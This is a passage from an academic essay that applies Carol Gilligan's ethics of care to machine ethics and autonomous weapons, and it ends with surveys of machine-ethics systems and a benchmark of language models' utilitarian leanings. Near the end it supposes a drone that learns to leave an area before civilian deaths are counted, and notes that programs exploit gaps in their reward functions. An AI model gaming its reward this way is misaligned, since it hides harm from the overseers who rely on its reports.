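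In *Moral Injury and the Ethic of Care*, Gilligan (2014) gives a later example from war, quoting a Vietnam veteran whose story the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay had recorded. Because of an intelligence error, the man's patrol killed civilians, many of them fishermen and children. His superiors told the men not to worry, celebrated the "body count" and handed out medals. The count may well have been accurate, but it left out who the dead were, which was the one thing he could not forget.

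Abstraction has advantages too. We want a judge to ignore that one of the parties went to her school, and a hospital that treats patients in order of urgency protects those who have no friends on the staff. Gilligan calls the two perspectives complementary. In her account, mature women come to see that they have rights as well as duties to care, and mature men come to see that leaving people alone can amount to indifference. But she also argues, in a passage that Santa Clara University quotes, that moving from justice to care "changes the definition of what constitutes a moral problem", so she does not see care as merely something to add to a decision after justice has settled it.

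Gilligan's target was broader than calculation, since she contrasts care mainly with a morality of rights. Her example is a twenty-five-year-old man, one of Kohlberg's high scorers, who defined morality as respecting people's rights and not interfering with them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, writers likewise usually contrast the approach with both Kantian and utilitarian ethics.

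In one respect, the ethics of care is closer to utilitarianism than to an ethics of rules, because it involves looking closely at consequences. When Amy considered how to choose between her responsibilities to herself and to others, she asked what would "make everybody happier". A woman at Gilligan's third level asked whether the druggist or Heinz's wife would be hurt more. Their answers lack the common scale a utilitarian would want, on which it makes no difference whose happiness or hurt it is. But a list of fixed rules, such as a robot's prohibitions, leaves out as much about the people involved as a utilitarian sum of happiness and hurt does.

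### From psychology to politics

Philosophers and political theorists soon turned these observations into a moral theory. Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education, described caring as a "feeling with" the other person, in a text included in Thompson Rivers University's *Feminist Ethics*. Her most distinctive idea, from her 1984 book *Caring*, is that caring takes two people. If I bring books to a friend who is too sick to read, I mean well, but the caring is complete only if he receives it as care. She concluded that we can have no duty to care for distant people with whom no such relation is possible. Many readers have found this hard to accept, and Claire would surely have disagreed.

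Sara Ruddick argued that the work of raising children can teach a way of thinking. Anyone who raises a child must keep it alive, help it grow and make it acceptable to others, and these aims often conflict. A father who watches his daughter climb a tree has to decide how much danger she needs to learn. People who do this every day become practised at protecting someone without controlling them completely. Ruddick called this work maternal but held that men could do it. She hoped that the same habits of thought would help people resist war.

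In *The Ethics of Care*, Virginia Held (2005) questions whether general rules can express all moral reasons. She gives the example of honouring one's parents. She thinks a son's real reason to honour his father may be that this particular father deserves it, rather than that children should honour their parents. One can explain why he deserves it only by describing how the two have treated each other over the years, and no conditional rule would cover that. A defender of rules could reply that any other son with exactly the same history would have the same reason. That seems true, but a rule that specified the history would be as long as the history itself and of little use to anyone else.

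Joan Tronto, a political scientist, asked who does the caring. Societies tend to leave it to women, servants and badly paid workers, and to treat it as a private matter. Tronto sees the distribution of this work as a political question, like the distribution of taxes. A minister who never has to think about who washes his elderly mother is privileged, even if he has never noticed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Ethics* summarises a related charge by the feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar, that traditional ethics dismissed the problems of looking after the young, the old and the sick as morally uninteresting.

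### How much men and women differ

Gilligan's early work suggested that women score lower than men on Kohlberg's scale and think more about care. There is little evidence for the first claim. In 1984 the psychologist Lawrence Walker reviewed 108 studies that used Kohlberg's measures and found very few major sex differences.

Gilligan had some evidence of her own for the second claim. She and Susan Pollak analysed stories that 88 men and 50 women in a psychology class had written about pictures, one of which showed two trapeze artists in mid-air without a net. Twenty-two percent of the women added a net in their stories, compared with 6% of the men. Gilligan took this as a sign that women attend to keeping people safe. The difference is striking, but it comes from one class, and 39 of the 50 women did not mention a net.

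Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, a meta-analysis of 2000, combined the results of many studies. They expressed the difference between the sexes as an effect size, which Hyde (2014) defines as

$$d=\frac{\text{mean for men}-\text{mean for women}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

A negative value means that women scored higher. For care reasoning, $d$ was −0.28, and for justice reasoning it was 0.19. Both differences go in the direction that Gilligan's work suggests, but both are small. According to W. W. Norton's *Methods Used to Study Sex/Gender Similarities and Differences*, the scores of two groups overlap by about 92% when the effect size is 0.2. The same calculation gives about 89% for 0.28. Put differently, if we picked a woman and a man at random, the woman would score higher on care about 58% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50%. (Both figures assume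 that scores follow a bell curve.)

The size of the difference also varied from study to study. The study characteristics that Jaffee and Hyde examined explained only 16% of this variation for care and 17% for justice, so we know little about when the difference is larger.

Later meta-analyses measured somewhat different things. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011) covers 19 studies of how well people notice that a situation raises a moral issue, and reports an average effect of 0.25 in favour of women. Levesque (2015), in *Meta-analysis provides new insights on gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas*, describes an analysis of 40 studies with 6,100 participants. Women were more reluctant to harm someone for a good result, but men and women hardly differed in how they weighed the results. This reluctance fits the nonviolence of Gilligan's third level, but it would fit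 a simple rule against killing equally well, so it is weak evidence of a distinct ethics of care.

A weak psychological finding does not refute the moral theory, because who tends to think in a certain way is a separate question from whether they are right. If psychologists proved that men and women think about care equally often, the druggist would have no better excuse for ignoring a dying woman, and the nurse would still need to notice why her patient won't eat. Likewise, a large sex difference would not have shown that the theory was true.

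If women do about as well as men on Kohlberg's scale, however, Gilligan can't use their scores as evidence that the scale undervalues care. She then has to rely on her reading of people like Amy and Claire, whose answers make sense once we see which question they were answering. I find that reading persuasive for Claire, who explained her reasons at length, but a little generous to Amy.

### The charge that care is women's work

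Critics accused Gilligan of essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share a fixed nature. If women are caring by nature, it is easy to conclude that they should do the caring. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Exploring Voices in a World of Difference* (1991), the journalist Susan Faludi wrote that Gilligan said she was not generalising about either sex but then seemed to do so. The psychologist Zella Luria told the Crimson that she saw no data to support Gilligan's message.

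Gilligan had answered such critics in 1986 in the feminist journal Signs. She wrote that she had deliberately called her book "in a different voice" rather than "in a woman's voice". Near the beginning of the book, in a passage that The Attic's *Carol Gilligan and the Book That Listened to Girls* quotes, she defines the voice by its theme and calls its association with women an empirical observation that is "not absolute".

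This reply is only partly convincing. The 1977 essay has a section headed "Characteristics of the Feminine Voice", and its subtitle refers to women's conceptions of self and morality, so her critics did not invent the connection. Gilligan has since conceded that by joining the two subjects in her title she set a trap for herself that took years to escape. She says she meant to point out a problem in psychological theory, but readers turned it into a problem about women.

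Gilligan later explained the link between women and care differently. In 2014 she called care "a feminist, not a 'feminine' ethic" and argued that boys start with the same capacity for it but learn to hide it. She relies partly on Niobe Way's interviews with adolescent boys. Early in high school, many of them told a best friend all their secrets. A few years later, most had lost these friendships, and some described keeping their feelings to themselves as part of becoming a man. On this account, care looks feminine because societies that rank men above women teach boys to be ashamed of it. The interviews make this plausible, though they can't rule out other reasons why teenagers grow apart.

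A related charge is that care ethics is a slave morality, which treats the habits that powerless people need to survive as virtues. For example, a wife who depends on her husband's income has good reason to become sensitive to his moods. Gilligan's levels of moral development offer an answer, because she treats self-sacrifice, such as that of the woman who gave up a pregnancy for her lover, as a stage that women should outgrow. But a woman who learns to count her own needs may still have a husband who leaves all the caring to her, and he would have to learn to share it for that to change.

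## The objection that moral machines leave out relationships

Gilligan studied people, and nobody seems to have published a work that applies her theory by name to the moral programs of military robots. Several authors come close. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) applies it to robots that look after patients. Terry (2015), in *Towards a Feminist Ethics of War*, a doctoral thesis, uses an ethics of care to judge drones that people fly. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in "Engineering Moral Failure?", a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), argues without Gilligan's help that moral agency depends on relations between people. The objection to ethical military robots has to be assembled from such sources. It runs roughly as follows:

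1. To make a moral choice, a machine needs inputs that its program can compare, such as scores, categories or statements that are true or false.
2. When the choice affects people, the program compares harm to interchangeable persons.
3. Some moral reasons exist only between particular persons.
4. The machine therefore misses those reasons.
5. So its verdicts are incomplete, and they are wrong wherever the missing reasons would have changed the answer.

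Many engineers would accept the first premise. The Andersons assume it in their method of deriving principles from scored duties, and they defend that method in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019).

The second premise needs a definition. Let $h_i$ be the harm to person $i$ and $V$ the program's verdict. Two people are interchangeable if the verdict stays the same when they swap harms:

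$$V(\dots,h_i,\dots,h_j,\dots)=V(\dots,h_j,\dots,h_i,\dots).$$

This is true of everyone in Jeremy's sum. In the ethical governor, it is true of any two people in the same category, so replacing the people in the taxi with the same number of other civilians would make no difference. But it isn't true of a program that gives a comrade double weight, as Gips's formula allows. The second premise therefore describes most existing designs fairly well, but it doesn't follow from the first.

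For the third premise, The Ethics Centre explains that a caring agent may have greater duties to people with whom she has particular bonds, or to people who are powerless. Such duties can rest on two kinds of reason. The first is a general rule that refers to a relationship, such as "Medics owe most to their own patients", which a programmer could write down. The second is the kind in Held's example of a son who honours his father because of how the two have treated each other, which no rule of a usable length would capture. The argument needs reasons of the second kind to work against a carefully designed program.

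The last step is easy to overstate, because in the funeral case the governor's incomplete reasoning still led to the same decision the American commanders made.

Critics who say that a machine misses relationships may mean that nobody has given it the relevant facts, that the facts lose their meaning once an engineer turns them into weights, or that only someone who takes part in relationships can understand what they require. Answering one of these complaints does not answer the others.

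### Facts that never reach the program

Clark and Enemark (2021), in *Drone warriors, revealed humanity, and a feminist ethics of care*, describe how a strike on one man also harms the people he looks after, even if they are miles from the explosion. A count of casualties leaves out this harm. They add that the video from an armed drone can show the operator these relationships before the strike. An operator might then kill a man knowing that his family will lose the person who cares for them.

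Terry cites the case of an American drone crew that spent weeks watching a bomb maker before killing him. They saw him leave for work in the morning and play soccer in his yard with his two little girls. A member of the Air Force said afterwards that the operators had thought about the daughters, whatever anyone else thought of the man. Crews who follow a target like this try to strike when his family is out, for instance at the market.

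A crew or a robot can therefore use facts about a family without counting the loss of a relationship as a harm. A crew that waits for market day uses its knowledge of the family only to predict where bystanders will be. A robot could do the same by searching over attack times as well as weapons and release positions. The girls would survive but still lose their father. The governor would count that loss only if someone added a new kind of harm to the variable called carnage.

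An engineer could add facts about relationships to a robot's program, at least where sensors or intelligence reports show who depends on whom. The complaint that these facts are missing is therefore a criticism of particular programs, and designers could use it to improve them.

### A bond turned into a number

Suppose an engineer makes the change. Let $C$ be the old measure of carnage, in deaths, $d$ the number of dependants who would lose their carer, and $\kappa$ the weight of each such loss:

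$$C'=C+\kappa d.$$

With $\kappa=0.2$, taking a parent from five children counts as much as killing one more bystander. The choice of 0.2 is arbitrary, but a better number would not satisfy the critic, who objects that the children's loss does not matter to them as a fraction of a stranger's life. The loss also gives somebody a duty to look after the children. The program leaves out that duty because it accounts for the children only when choosing a bomb.

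A fixed weight can even favour the wrong action. Suppose the medicine-carrying robot gives the marine with the fractured leg double weight because he is a comrade. The marine then says the patients at the hospital are his friends and tells the robot to go on. His bond with them is now a reason to leave him, but the double weight still favours staying. An engineer could add an exception for this case, and then another for a marine who says such things only because he is in shock.

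Moffat (2023), in *Relational Approaches to Autonomous Systems Ethics*, gives a more general reason to distrust fixed values. Moffat argues that designers cannot simply implant ethical values in an autonomous system, because the values depend on context and on how people use the system. The paper discusses autonomous systems broadly, with drones among its examples. It draws partly on Abeba Birhane, who points out that a society's idea of fairness changes over time. Moffat wants the people who build these systems to keep examining their own practice, and warns that any new framework may become another list of rules. An instruction to "add 0.2 for every dependant" would be an example of such a rule.

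Defenders of weights usually argue that people also make trade-offs. If a medic would leave a wounded friend to save twenty strangers but not to save two, an observer can correctly say that the friend's life counts for between two and twenty of theirs, so the critic cannot object to trade-offs as such. But the number describes a pattern in the medic's past choices and may not predict what he would do if the friend begged him to go. Schwarz cites Thomas Beschorner and Florian Krause, who argue that human decisions differ from mathematical optimisation. People imagine how an uncertain future might turn out, can depart from a procedure unexpectedly, and know that others will judge them.

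### Understanding that comes from taking part

The most ambitious objection is that no data or weights could give a machine moral understanding, because such understanding arises only among beings who depend on one another. Schwarz, who defends a view of this kind, writes that people can trust one another because each knows that the others can be hurt too, and that this shared vulnerability is the basis of moral demands. The word "responsibility" comes from a Latin verb for making a pledge, and a pledge needs someone to receive it. Schwarz concludes that no machine can do this kind of "relational, affective and reflexive" reasoning, and that this should matter deeply in life-and-death decisions.

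*Authoritarian Recursions* (2025) takes a similar position, citing the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. On his account, moral responsibility requires another person to be present, so that an encounter and an appeal are possible. For example, a man caught behind a wall can beg a soldier not to shoot, but he cannot appeal to a heat sensor.

These arguments give good reasons to deny that a machine is morally responsible for what it does, but weaker reasons to think that it would decide badly. A smoke alarm feels no fear, but it detects a fire better than a sleeping family does. To show that a robot would decide badly, critics would need cases in which people who take part in relationships notice something that a machine could not learn from descriptions or examples. Schwarz's argument is conceptual, and she reports no experiment comparing people with machines.

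The argument from participation also counts against much human warfare. A gunner who fires at map coordinates never meets the people there. Even the drone crew that watched the two girls had only a one-sided connection with the family, since the father could not see the crew or plead with them. Schwarz would probably accept some of this, since she denies that an operator can meaningfully exercise moral responsibility when artificial intelligence speeds up finding and attacking targets. But then the fault lies in fast, distant killing, whether or not a machine makes the final decision.

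*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* adds a worry about soldiers. Its author, Gökhan Güneysu, argues that soldiers acquire military virtues through repeated practice, and that armies that delegate this practice to machines will gradually lose those virtues. He calls this moral deskilling. A sergeant who has never had to decide whether a frightened driver at a checkpoint is dangerous may decide badly when the machine breaks down. This would be a reason for caution even if all the machine's decisions were correct.

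Schwarz also accuses some defenders of autonomous weapons of losing sight of the person who dies. She quotes Cappuccio and colleagues, who argue that only beings with a conscience risk trauma when ordered to kill, and that there is a moral duty to minimise the trauma of war, so armies ought to replace soldiers with autonomous weapons. The trauma is serious, and Terry cites a 2011 Pentagon study in which almost a third of the drone pilots surveyed suffered from burnout. But the target appears in neither premise, and Schwarz is right that the argument treats killing as a problem mainly for the killer.

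Her criticism is less fair to Riesen, whose case for autonomous weapons she also discusses. The principle she quotes from him forbids means that violate justice or make the world worse, which presumably covers the people on the ground. But he does not say how anyone would measure either one.

### Utilitarian sums and impartial rules

All three complaints have a narrow and a wide form. The narrow form applies only to utilitarian calculation. The objection is that a machine that adds up harms across people will let enough benefits to strangers outweigh anything one person owes another. The wide form applies to every impartial system, including one that follows rules without calculating.

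"Never attack civilians" is such a rule. The narrow form of the objection doesn't apply to it because the rule doesn't involve adding anything up. But it treats civilians as interchangeable, just as Jeremy's sum does, since it protects each of them for the same reason, regardless of their relationships to other people. So if the fault is treating people as interchangeable, the rule has it too.

The narrow form of the objection does not apply to a large part of Arkin's design, because his governor checks its prohibitions before it calculates anything. Shim and Arkin later built a governor for robots that assist patients with Parkinson's disease and their carers, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) classes its ethics as deontological. The narrow form therefore does not apply to that robot at all, although the robot's whole purpose is to help with a relationship between two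 people.

Gilligan's argument supports the wide form of the objection because of what it was aimed at. *Gilligan’s Revision of Kohlberg’s Theory of Moral Development*, a textbook chapter, describes her target as a model founded on justice and rights. Jake reasoned from a principle, much as a robot might reason from a stored prohibition. If her argument applies to utilitarian robots, it therefore applies just as well to robots that follow the Geneva Conventions.

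More recent critics also mostly take the wide view. Terry objects that just war theory, including its rights-based versions, treats people in the abstract and in isolation from one another. Moffat criticises both the utilitarian aims set for autonomous systems and Kant's ideal of an agent who gives rules to himself. Schwarz borrows the phrase "abstract utilitarianism" from McQuillan, who uses it for the way machine learning orders the world in general, a broader meaning than the phrase suggests. She also denies that morality is simply a system of rules.

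A designer can respond to the narrow form by adding hard constraints to the sum, as Arkin's team did. Such constraints can't answer the wide form, but that form is harder to defend, because impartial rules protect people for whom nobody in the area has any affection. A foreign family at a checkpoint may be safer with a soldier who obeys a rule about civilians than with one who acts on his attachments, which are mostly to the men beside him. Someone who accepts the wide form has to explain how the soldier is already connected to that family. Claire answered that we are connected to strangers too, but she was thinking of helping them and did not have to consider an enemy.

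### Questions at the graveside and on the road

Applied to the two test cases, the care perspective leads first to more questions. A care theorist would want to know things that the programs do not represent:

| Case | What the programs work with | What a care theorist would also ask |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers at a funeral | The type of target, the kill zone, a landmark nearby | Whom are they burying, and are relatives there? Who depends on the men? Could the drone wait? How will the town live with the soldiers who bombed a burial? |
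| Marine with a fractured leg | Estimates of pleasure, degrees of duty, or orders and rules | Does he agree to the treatment? Is he afraid to be left alone? Is a comrade close enough to help? Can the hospital wait? Who promised the medicine to whom? |

In the funeral case, an engineer could easily supply some of the missing facts, such as that the target group is holding a burial, and add a rule against attacking such groups anywhere. If the engineer instead added mourning to the carnage total, enough military importance could outweigh it. But a rule about burials would not cover soldiers who have put down their weapons to dig a dead friend out of the rubble. Someone who has lost a friend would probably see at once that the two scenes are alike. The argument from participation presupposes an answer to whether a program could also recognize the similarity, which is an empirical question.

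Even so, a care theorist would not necessarily spare the men. They may attack a patrol tomorrow whose members also have friends and children, and the commander has a responsibility to that patrol. The care perspective changes what the commander must consider, but she still has to make the decision.

In the marine's case, a care theorist would begin much as Amy did, by denying that there are only two options. The robot could ask the hospital how urgent the delivery is, or call for another marine to sit with him. Jeremy compares the actions its user enters and cannot look for others. A better program could look for them, which would remove part of the complaint about missing facts.

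It is harder to say whose relationships are at stake. The robot is nobody's comrade, so on the third premise it has no relational reasons of its own. But the marines who sent it do, and if it drives past a wounded marine, he may feel that his unit has left him behind. A robot can therefore betray someone on behalf of other people without having any bonds itself, though it is less clear that it can be loyal on their behalf. Traction might save the life of a marine who is bleeding to death, and he would surely want it, even if Noddings is right that caring is complete only when the other person receives it as care and the robot's treatment therefore may not count.

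### Feminist critics of autonomous weapons

Feminist work on autonomous weapons often objects to them on grounds other than care. Acheson (2020), in *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems*, connects the weapons with patriarchy and militarised ideas of masculinity, and sees them as part of an increasing abstraction of violence. Kanetake (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems*, draws on liberal, critical race and postmodern feminism to examine the demand for "meaningful human control", and asks which humans have that control and which are absent. Her question would remain even if a machine understood relationships perfectly, because a small group of similar people might still decide how it used that understanding.

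*Narratives of Security and Ethics in Humanitarian Arms Control*, a master's thesis by Araújo de Lima (2022), applies the political theorist Fiona Robinson's version of the ethics of care to the UN talks of 2021. It compares the statements of Israel and Palestine. On her reading, the Palestinian delegation connected people's security with their gender and ethnicity, while Israel's statements removed these relational aspects of people's lives and put the state's military needs first. She also argues that Israel treated only certain concerns as relevant to arms control. The thesis covers only two delegations, chosen for their history with each other, so it is weak evidence about the talks as a whole. But it suggests that diplomats can exclude relationships from the discussion long before an engineer chooses a machine's inputs.

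Stop Killer Robots' *Gender and Killer Robots* comes closer to the argument from participation. The campaign describes autonomous weapons as "void of human compassion or doubt" and says that they would not question an order to rape if someone had programmed them to carry it out. Shepp (2014), in *Can You Teach A Robot Right From Wrong?*, a round-up of blog posts, reports a related argument by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who points out that war crimes are often a deliberate policy. In the Bosnian War, Serb commanders ordered soldiers to commit rape and threatened to castrate those who refused, whereas a robot would carry out such an order without being threatened.

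Filip Spagnoli replies, in the same round-up, that human commanders have always given such orders, and that it is easier to monitor a few programmers than to correct the prejudices of many soldiers. That may be true in an army whose leaders want to obey the law, but in Bosnia the leaders who would have monitored the programmers were giving the orders. A soldier's compassion is an unreliable safeguard, as the threats suggest, but it does not depend on the leaders' good will.

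### Lawful or wise

The direct reply to this objection is that a weapon needs only to be lawful. Nobody expects a rifle to understand grief, and an autonomous weapon that obeys the law of war likewise does everything that can reasonably be asked of it. Any wisdom has to come from the people who decide where to send it. Lin and colleagues similarly wrote that nobody needs to build a truly ethical robot. *The Robots of Deon* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, describes the practical purpose of robot ethics as largely to restrain killing machines so that they follow the rules of war, and suggests that public relations is another purpose.

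Terry also cites an argument for keeping care out of a soldier's decisions. Carrick, a writer on military education, warns that teaching soldiers the ethics of care takes them outside their role and into situations where they lack a reliable moral compass. A soldier who tries to work out what he owes to everyone in a village may become confused, or may favour the people he likes. Terry replies that soldiers need a more flexible ethics because their work already raises such questions. She quotes a British instructor who had seen drone operators hesitate at an order and wonder, "do I have to do this?"

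That hesitation points to a difficulty with the reply. The law of war mostly tells soldiers what they may not do. It often permits an attack without requiring it, so a soldier can spare someone out of pity or because she sees that the killing would be pointless. Arkin's governor has very little of this discretion, because it has no further grounds for holding fire once an attack passes its tests. A robot that replaces a reluctant soldier may therefore kill more people while breaking fewer laws. *Handle With Care* (2022) is subtitled "Autonomous Weapons and Why the Laws of War Are Not Enough", and this kind of mercy is one thing the law does not require.

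The reply also requires less of the machine than its defenders have sometimes promised. If Arkin's robot is merely lawful, the objection about relationships does not refute it, but the name "ethical governor" overstates what it does. If the robot is supposed to behave more humanely than a soldier, its defenders have to consider what a humane soldier would notice at a funeral. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but still argues that there is something ethically problematic about it.

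How far lawfulness is enough probably depends on what the people who launch the weapon can know. An officer who sends a loitering munition against a radar station in the desert can consider beforehand almost everything that matters about the people nearby, but one who sends it to patrol a populated valley for six hours cannot know, for example, whose funeral people there will be attending. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, the Andersons, who have spent years defending machine ethics, propose a stricter test, that people should not allow a machine to act autonomously where there is no consensus on the right thing for it to do.

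## How utilitarian machine ethics is in practice

The Andersons' test applies to any machine that makes moral decisions, whatever theory it follows. Many critics, however, object specifically to utilitarianism and assume that it dominates machine ethics. The narrow form of the objection about relationships depends on this assumption, because it applies only to machines that add up harms across people.

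Whether it is true depends on what makes a machine utilitarian. Some people mean the theory that the designers name. Others mean the mathematical form, in which the program gives every option a score and picks the highest. The objection is really about substance, that is, about programs whose score is a sum of well-being in which everyone counts equally. A machine can be utilitarian in one of these ways and not in the others:

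| System | In name | In form | In substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| W.D. | No, its designers name Ross's duties | Yes | No, it adds up duties |
| Ethical governor | No, its designers name the laws of war | Only when it searches for the least carnage | Only in that search, and only in part |
| Program trained with a reward and a moral penalty | Often its designers name no theory | Yes | Depends on the reward |
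| Bringsjord's theorem prover | No | No | Depends on the axioms |

### What a score can express

Suppose a medic ranks three options for the robot that meets the wounded marine on its way to the hospital. Ideally, it would call a comrade to treat him and then drive on. If no comrade is near, it should stop and treat him itself. Driving past without calling anyone would be worst. Her reasons are that nobody leaves a comrade alone and that the unit has promised the medicine to the hospital.

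An engineer can give these options the scores 3, 2 and 1 and program the robot to pick the available option with the highest score. The robot will then do what the medic wants, although she never added up anyone's well-being. The scores 100, 7 and −2 would work equally well, because only their order matters.

The same trick works for any consistent ranking of a finite list of options. A ranking is consistent if the medic can compare any two options and if, whenever she thinks $x$ at least as good as $y$ and $y$ at least as good as $z$, she also thinks $x$ at least as good as $z$. Writing $x\succeq y$ for "$x$ is at least as good as $y$", one suitable score is

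$$u(x)=\text{the number of options } y \text{ for which } x\succeq y.$$

A care theorist, a Kantian and a utilitarian can each score their options numerically, as long as their rankings are consistent. Each person's favourite option gets the highest number, and two options get the same number only if that person thinks they are equally good.

That condition excludes some people. The medic might think that stopping for the marine and driving on to the hospital are so different that neither is better, without thinking them equally good. If they were equal, any small improvement to one would settle the matter. But suppose the robot could leave the marine a blanket before driving on. That is better than driving on without leaving one, yet it hardly settles whether the robot should have stopped. No score can represent this, because stopping would need the same number as driving on with the blanket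 and driving on without it, and those two need different numbers.

The robot must do one thing or the other, and some score will produce whichever action the medic would settle for. But the score doesn't record that the choice was hard or that somebody may owe the marine an apology. This is a real limit on scores, and people who say that relationships cannot be weighed may have something like it in mind.

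### A penalty that works like a prohibition

*Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) draws the usual contrast between weighted sums and hard constraints, but in the mathematics it is less sharp. The moral term that engineers subtract from a reward can itself act as a prohibition if it is large enough. Let $b(a)$ be the military benefit of an attack $a$ on a scale from 0 to 100, let $v(a)$ be 1 if the attack breaks a prohibition and 0 if it does not, and let $M$ be a penalty:

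$$u(a)=b(a)-M\,v(a).$$

With invented benefits for three options, the scores are as follows:

| Option | Benefit | Breaks a prohibition? | Score if $M=40$ | Score if $M=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a bomb that also damages a hospital | 90 | Yes | 50 | −910 |
| Fire a missile that spares the hospital | 40 | No | 40 | 40 |
| Hold fire | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |

With the small penalty, the robot bombs the hospital, but with the large one it fires the missile. Because no benefit exceeds 100, the large penalty also ensures that the robot never chooses a forbidden attack when it can hold fire. Any penalty above 100 therefore has exactly the same effect as a hard constraint.

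This works only if benefits have an upper limit, and it can fail when harm is uncertain. If the bomb has only a 3% chance of damaging the hospital, the expected penalty is 30, the bomb scores 60, and the robot drops it. An engineer who wants to rule out such gambles needs a separate limit on risk, much as the governor has a separate threshold for certainty about the target.

It also matters whose violations $v$ counts. If it counted everyone's, the robot would commit one war crime to prevent two by somebody else, which most deontologists would forbid. To match their view, $v$ has to count only the robot's own violations. A score can include this distinction, although the utilitarian sum cannot because it ignores who does the harm. We can therefore infer very little about a robot's moral theory from the fact that it maximises a score, unless we also know what goes into the score.

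### What engineers have built

Tolmeijer and colleagues provide the most careful count of ethical machines by theory. They examined 49 papers, describing 48 machines that somebody had built or had specified in enough detail to build. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each one. The result has 50 entries, because the paper that introduced both Jeremy and W.D. appears twice:

| Type of theory | Entries |
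|---|---|
| Deontological | 15 |
| Consequentialist | 9 |
| Particularist | 2 |
| Hybrid in which rules dominate | 6 |
| Hybrid in which consequences dominate | 1 |
| Hybrid with no clear order | 5 |
| Left for the user to configure | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 8 |

Rules come first in 21 entries and consequences in 10. Arkin's design is among the six hybrids in which rules dominate. W.D. is classed as deontological even though it multiplies and adds, so the assessors evidently did not treat arithmetic as a sign of utilitarianism. Nearly all the consequentialist machines judge individual acts by their results instead of looking for the most beneficial rules.

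The lead for rules is less solid than it looks. Four of the 15 deontological entries are papers by the Andersons, so much of the lead comes from one team. The categories are also debatable. The assessors could not agree on four papers, which they classed as "ambiguous". They then asked 45 authors to check the results, and 12 of the 18 who replied suggested changes or further citations, mostly minor ones. The survey also covers only published work, so it leaves out software that armies keep secret. Even so, utilitarianism seems very unlikely to have dominated the field that these papers represent.

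The survey has no category for care. It mentions people's duties to their own parents only as an example of one branch of deontology. Particularism comes closest to Held's view. Particularists treat moral rules as rules of thumb and think that the same fact can matter differently in different situations. Only two papers took this approach, and none relied on virtue ethics alone. Tolmeijer and colleagues explain that general rules are easier to encode than a response to unforeseen cases. In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) similarly suggest that rules and utilitarianism are popular because a computer can readily follow a rule or calculate the best result. If they are right, researchers have chosen theories at least as much for ease of programming as from ethical conviction.

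At least one system has since included care ethics among the several ethical theories it supports. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes this system, CHAL, and defines care ethics by relationships and responsibilities of care.

### What machine learning changed

Most of the designs in that survey are programs with hand-written rules. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews research up to the start of 2024 that combines machine ethics with reinforcement learning, which might have moved the field towards utilitarianism. It lists 12 consequentialist entries (one printed twice), 12 deontological ones and four based on virtue ethics. Another 13 take their values from human experts, and five have no specified theory. The review gives its total as 62 papers in one place and 48 in another, so these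 numbers are approximate.

All these programs aim at a reward, so they are all utilitarian in form, but the reviewers did not classify them all that way. They called work deontological if the researchers wrote down social norms and had the program maximise a score based on them, and consequentialist if the paper mentioned no such norms. The reviewers could therefore count a paper as consequentialist just because the researchers did not say what moral theory they had in mind, so the number of consequentialist papers is probably too high.

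Papers about a simple game show how fragile such counts are. In the "public civility game", rubbish blocks an agent's way to its goal, and the agent must learn to put it in a bin instead of throwing it at the other agents. One team wrote four papers that use this game, and the review classes two of them as consequentialist and two as deontological. The papers may differ enough to justify this, but readers would learn little from the totals about whether the game's agent was a utilitarian. Two other papers use a vegan version of Pac-Man in which it is wrong to eat the ghosts. The program still maximises its score, but it has learned something closer to a dietary rule than to a concern for total well-being.

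In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) review 172 papers, published up to November 2023, on making artificial intelligence act according to human values. They conclude, in terms similar to the critics' claim, that consequentialism and utilitarianism "have thrived under machine learning paradigms", while most of the deontological papers were theoretical analyses and not working systems. They attribute this to the popularity of reward and utility functions and to utilitarianism's existing history in economics. They do not report how many papers used each theory.

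Their explanation mainly concerns the form. It is compatible with Tolmeijer and colleagues' result, because a field can express everything as scores without making the scores utilitarian. But the form may still influence the substance, because engineers who must supply a reward will look for something to count, and deaths are easier to count than betrayals. McKinlay and colleagues also report that utility functions often fail to capture what their designers want, and that programs learn to exploit the gaps. A drone that loses points for every civilian death it detects might learn to leave the area before anyone can count the bodies. Utilitarians would object to this serious fault as strongly as anyone else.

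### What language models say about harm and impartiality

Language models usually have no official moral theory, so researchers have to infer one from their answers. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire designed for people. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four statements measure whether someone would accept harm to innocent people for a greater good. The other five measure impartial concern for everyone's good, even when it requires personal sacrifice. A thorough utilitarian would score high on both parts.

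The researchers tested 15 models from 2023 and 2024. To reduce the effect of wording, they used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and asked each question ten times. These are some of the average scores:

| Respondent | Impartial concern | Harming some to help others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
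| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Ordinary people | 3.65 | 3.31 |

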